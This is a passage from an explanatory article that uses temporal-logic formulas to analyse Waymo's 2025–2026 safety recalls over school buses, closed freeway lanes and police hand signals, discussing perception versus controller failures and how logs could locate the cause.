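where "bus_signal" means that a nearby school bus is giving either of these signals.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about an incident in Atlanta. A Waymo car approached a stopped bus from a side street on the bus's right. As NHTSA describes it, the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and passed the extended stop arm on the other side.

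Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted in December for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's software includes features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. A car yielding to a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

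The specification evidently contained a rule about school buses, since the cars were stopping or slowing for them. The trouble came from a second rule, which might look like this:

G(blocking → F[0, 5 s] moving)

The five seconds are illustrative. If moving means passing the bus, the car cannot obey both rules when the bus keeps its arm out for longer than that. Two corrections could each prevent the violation. The engineer can improve the prediction so that "blocking" is false when a bus has stopped to let children off, or add an exception to the second rule:

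G((blocking ∧ ¬bus_signal) → F[0, 5 s] moving)

Waymo says its updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on, which matches the exception. This is the more robust repair, because a false report of "blocking" then does no harm as long as the car detects the bus's signals.

If the cars had detected those signals throughout, the reported traces would also violate the school-bus rule, and a monitor on the car could raise an alarm. Waymo found the first known case, on 22 September 2025, through its own monitoring. The car had slowed to 5 mph and then continued. A formula that only required a stopped car to stay stopped would have missed this case, because the car never stopped.

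### Did the school-bus fix work?

Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update was an adequate remedy and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

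The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the later period was much longer. The faulty behaviour had been widespread for about two months when the update was completed, and the query came almost twelve months after that. If the update had cut the monthly rate by 80%, there would still have been about 2.3 incidents after it for every 2 before. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March. If the incidents also stopped in March, the later period was only about four months, and a majority after the update would mean that the rate fell by roughly half at most. Both calculations assume that the cars met the same number of school buses each month. Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can estimate the change more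 precisely, because NHTSA's total is confidential.

The published counts also measure different things. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. Claims Journal reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and the Atlanta schools six. NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin.

If the logs from after the update record "bus_signal" as true while the car passes the bus, some other rule still overrides the duty to stop. If they record it as false, perception failed, and a new ranking of the rules could not have helped. Perception could fail because a flashing lamp is dark in many frames, or because a car on the right of the bus may not have a view of the stop arm on the left. A complete log should also include any questions the car sent to a remote operator and the answers, since a person can supply a wrong value too.

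The update also changed the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways, which makes it harder to attribute any improvement to the new ranking. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, both after the update, and has not yet determined the probable cause.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

The rule for closed lanes looks simple:

G(lane_closed → ¬enter_lane)

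Cones, a sign at the ramp, a construction schedule or a police car can each show that a lane is closed, so the software needs a definition of "closed" that covers all of them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles. On two days in April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, which suggests a perception failure. The company did not explain whether the software had a class for such signs and missed them, or had no such class.

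On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a controller error and the second a perception error. The "and/or" does not specify which occurred in each car, although the logs should show whether the software had reported the lane as closed. The form's separate field for the cause is empty.

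The version that NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy only in general terms. Waymo's amended version of 2 July gives more detail. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Slowing down reduces the harm from an uncertain reading. Waymo also improved its handling of planned construction zones, which can give the car information beyond what its sensors detect, but not about a lane that the police closed five minutes ago.

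All the vehicles had the update by 29 June, but the incidents continued. Drawing on the new recall documents, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Because the June update addressed both recognition and ranking, the new incidents alone don't show which of the two still fails.

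In another case, the cause may have been how the software defined a proposition. California police sometimes slow all freeway traffic by weaving a patrol car across the lanes with its lights on. A Waymo car tried to pass one of these rolling roadblocks and briefly drove onto the shoulder. If the software defined "lane_closed" by cones and signs, the proposition would have been false and the car would have satisfied the formula. Public accounts do not include Waymo's definition.

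California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide, then filed a new recall on 19 November. Waymo is still working on a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). For now the cars follow a much simpler rule, G ¬on_freeway, which they can check using a map and their position, without recognising cones or police manoeuvres.

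Reports differ on the size of the recall. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871. The June recall covered the same number, so the figure may come from there.

### Cars that did not stay stopped for a police officer

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over how its cars behave at intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. According to Rivers, the problem was that cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November.

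Maierhofer and colleagues left police signals out of their junction rules, but an engineer can write this one as

G(officer_stop → (stationary W officer_release))

Here "officer_stop" means an officer is signalling this car to stop, and "officer_release" means an officer is signalling it to go. The formula uses weak until because the officer may never give the signal to go.

As written, the formula gives a moving car no time to brake, so the engineer can split it in two:

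- G(officer_stop → F[0, 5 s] (stationary ∨ officer_release))
- G((officer_stop ∧ stationary) → (stationary W officer_release))

The second formula continues to apply after the officer lowers the hand. A simpler rule, G(officer_stop → stationary), does not. The difference matters when a lorry hides the officer:

| Step | Officer | Reported signal | Simpler rule | Weak-until rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
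| 1 | signals the car to stop | stop | car must stay | car must stay |
| 2 | lowers the hand | none | car may go | car must stay |
| 3 | is behind a lorry | none | car may go | car must stay |
| 4 | waves the cross traffic on | release (wrong) | car may go | car may go |

The protection at steps 2 and 3 depends on how the engineer defines the release. If "officer_release" is true whenever the software does not detect a stop signal, the original formula becomes G(officer_stop → (stationary W ¬officer_stop)), which is logically equivalent to the simpler rule. The car may then leave as soon as the lorry blocks its view. This definition would be reasonable for a school bus, because drivers may go once the bus has switched off its lights and retracted its arm, but an officer who lowers a hand has not released anyone. Voting over the last five frames would not solve the problem, since a lorry can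 hide a person for much longer than half a second.

Even with a good definition, several misreadings would defeat the rule:

- The software misses the stop signal. "officer_stop" is never true, and the car drives into the intersection.
- It takes a wave meant for another lane as a release, as at step 4.
- It accepts a release from a bystander, perhaps because the tracker confused two people while the lorry was passing. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer.
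- It misses a genuine release, and the car blocks the intersection.

If the controller obeys the reported values, the reported trace satisfies the weak-until rule in all four cases, so the evidence would have to come from the raw video.

An engineer could identify the cause of the collision behind the recall from the specification and the log entry for the moment the car moved off. If the log contains a release that the officer never gave, the definition or the detection was wrong. If it contains no release and the specification included the weak-until rule, the controller broke that rule. If the specification included only the simpler rule, the car followed its specification, which the engineer has to rewrite. Press accounts of the recall do not give this information.

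The rule also needs a way out for a car that misses its release or whose officer has gone home. An engineer can add

G((officer_stop ∧ stationary) → F[0, 60 s] (officer_release ∨ operator_called))

so that a remote operator looks at the scene after a minute at most. Hogan raises one more problem, in which the police direct a robotaxi onto a highway that it isn't allowed to use. While the freeway restriction lasts, following the officer would violate G ¬on_freeway, so the specification has to rank the two rules before a car meets that officer.
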